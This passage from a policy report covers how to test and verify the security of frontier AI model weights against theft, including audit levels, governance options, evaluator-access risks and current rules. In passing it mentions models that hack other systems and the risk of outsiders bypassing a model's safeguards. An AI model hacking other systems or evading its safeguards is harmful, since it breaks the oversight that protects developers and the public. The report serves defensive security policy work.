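The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

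An AAL-1 audit can establish very little about theft, because the auditor mostly examines one AI system from outside and largely takes the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 audit can reveal basic failures of security controls. But much of the testing at both levels concerns how models behave, and an auditor could complete an audit at either level without trying to steal anything. A lab that wants an audit to support an SL3 claim should add the stand-in test to the contract.

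The AALs are themselves a tier scheme, and nobody has shown that conclusions at AAL-3 are right more often than those at AAL-1. It is plausible, since government assessors found many faults that defence contractors had missed when scoring themselves. A direct test would be to plant 20 known faults in a lab's systems and send in separate teams at AAL-1 and AAL-2. The extra cost of AAL-2 would look worthwhile if the AAL-1 team found five faults and the AAL-2 team found 15, but not if they found 11 and 12.

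### Who could require the tests

In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to govern AI security, which differ widely in whether they require anyone to test the lab's defenses by attacking it.

| Approach | Who has to comply | How someone checks | Security achieved, in the study's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections, incident reports and independent government penetration tests | High |
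| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Outside audits, vulnerability scans and incident reports | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside audits, vulnerability scans and incident reports | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No common check; wider access to government testing and staff vetting | Low |

Only government-enforced standards make government penetration tests part of compliance, so they are best suited to checking SL4. They also put the heaviest burden on companies and would need new legislation. The study's ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, and a badly staffed regulator could easily do worse than a demanding industry body.

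The approaches can also be combined. An industry body could run stand-in tests for SL2 and SL3, and a government team could test the few labs that claim a higher level. Rosen and Covino propose federal accreditation for outside auditors of AI developers, which could help keep weak testers out of either scheme.

### Keeping assessors from becoming another way in

Every assessor with access to a lab gives attackers one more person to bribe or impersonate. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, set out seven risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model:

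- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen or misused credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The paper rates these risks for six types of access, from sending queries to inspecting the model's internals and computing systems. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are judgements, like RAND's scores. Google supported the project. The paper does not cover government regulators, so a state red team would need separate rules.

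Assessing weight security often requires less access than evaluating a model. The assessor needs settings, logs and lists of accounts, but rarely the weights themselves. If 15 people can reach the weights and five auditors get the same access, the number of people who could steal them rises by a third. If the auditors use a stand-in file instead of the real weights, that number can stay at 15. The auditors' notes still need protection, because a list of untested routes to the weights would be very useful to a thief. The red team should also try to get in through the auditors' accounts.

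### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the three main sets of rules for US and European AI developers requires a RAND level or a measured success rate against theft.

| Rules | Legal force | What they require on weight security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Optional way to comply with a binding law | A description of attackers and measures, plus some testing |
| California's SB 53 | State law | A published description |
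| White House accord | Voluntary | No level, description or test specific to theft |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an assessment that would predict protection. Its safety and security commitments are for developers of the most capable models, and a developer that signs must define a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and protection against insider threats among the measures drawn from the code. The code's security requirement does not apply to a model less capable than some model whose weights are already public.

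The code also includes red-teaming and outside security reviews among its assurance measures, but sets no pass mark. METR's example uses RAND's SL3 goal for one of its risk tiers, though METR notes that the code does not prescribe those tiers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance with the law in other ways, and enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

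SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer could comply by describing modest security and providing it, so the law is more useful for holding developers to their commitments than for improving their security.

The White House accord of September 2026 requires more checking. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The auditor has to assess whether the controls work as intended. But the controls quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concern dangerous capabilities, alignment and models that hack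 other systems, and don't mention theft of weights.

The six signatories agreed in December to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on board oversight is weaker, as each company only "will aim to" have an independent committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies could still add theft of weights to their auditors' contracts, and doing so will probably never be easier than it is now.

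### Objections to testing and publishing

Publishing results could help attackers. If a report names bribery as a lab's weakest route, a foreign agency learns where to start. The lab can publish the weakest rating without naming the route, and give the details to its board and regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split between public summaries and full reports. The public version should still give the number of attempts, successes and detections, the class of attacker and the expiry date. This information is much more useful to outsiders than a list of controls, and of little use to a thief.

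Testing costs money and takes time from people who could be fixing known flaws. Thirty operations at OC3's $1 million limit would cost $30 million, which is a lot even for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model. Most attempts could cost much less, because testers can start from inside the network or use AI agents. Live tests can also interrupt research, so a lab might reasonably begin with a copy of its network and save the real one for a few attempts. If the lab already knows that 150 people can each copy the weights without help, it should fix that before paying for a test.

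The most serious objection is that a lab may hide the tests it fails. Suppose a red team has a 50 per cent chance of success against a weak lab. If the lab commissions five exercises, it has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of stopping the red team at least once, and it can publish only that result. A single published success is therefore almost worthless as evidence unless readers know how many exercises took place.

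The remedy is to register each exercise with an outside body before it starts and count a missing result as a failure. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Registration would not catch a company that secretly rehearses before the official test. Protection for whistleblowers would help, as would a regulator that responds to a failed test by asking for repairs before considering a fine.

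Confidential reporting can make honesty less risky. Since 1976, US pilots have reported mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Some channels for reporting AI incidents already exist. Under the EU code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. SB 53 also has a reporting system, but it covers theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it would not cover a spy agency secretly copying them. Neither system collects records of failed red-team exercises. Rosen and Covino want a federal centre that combines classified intelligence with risk reports from industry, which would be a natural place to keep those records.

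Pooled test results could also show whether security levels predict protection, much sooner than data on real thefts could. Suppose testers of equal skill succeed in 30 per cent of attempts against labs at one level and 10 per cent at the next. Detecting that difference would take about 59 attempts per level by the sample-size formula given earlier, or about 12 at each of five labs. The real number would be higher because attempts at the same lab are not fully independent. Labs could still plausibly complete the tests within a year or two, whereas counting real intrusions would take 86 years in the earlier example.
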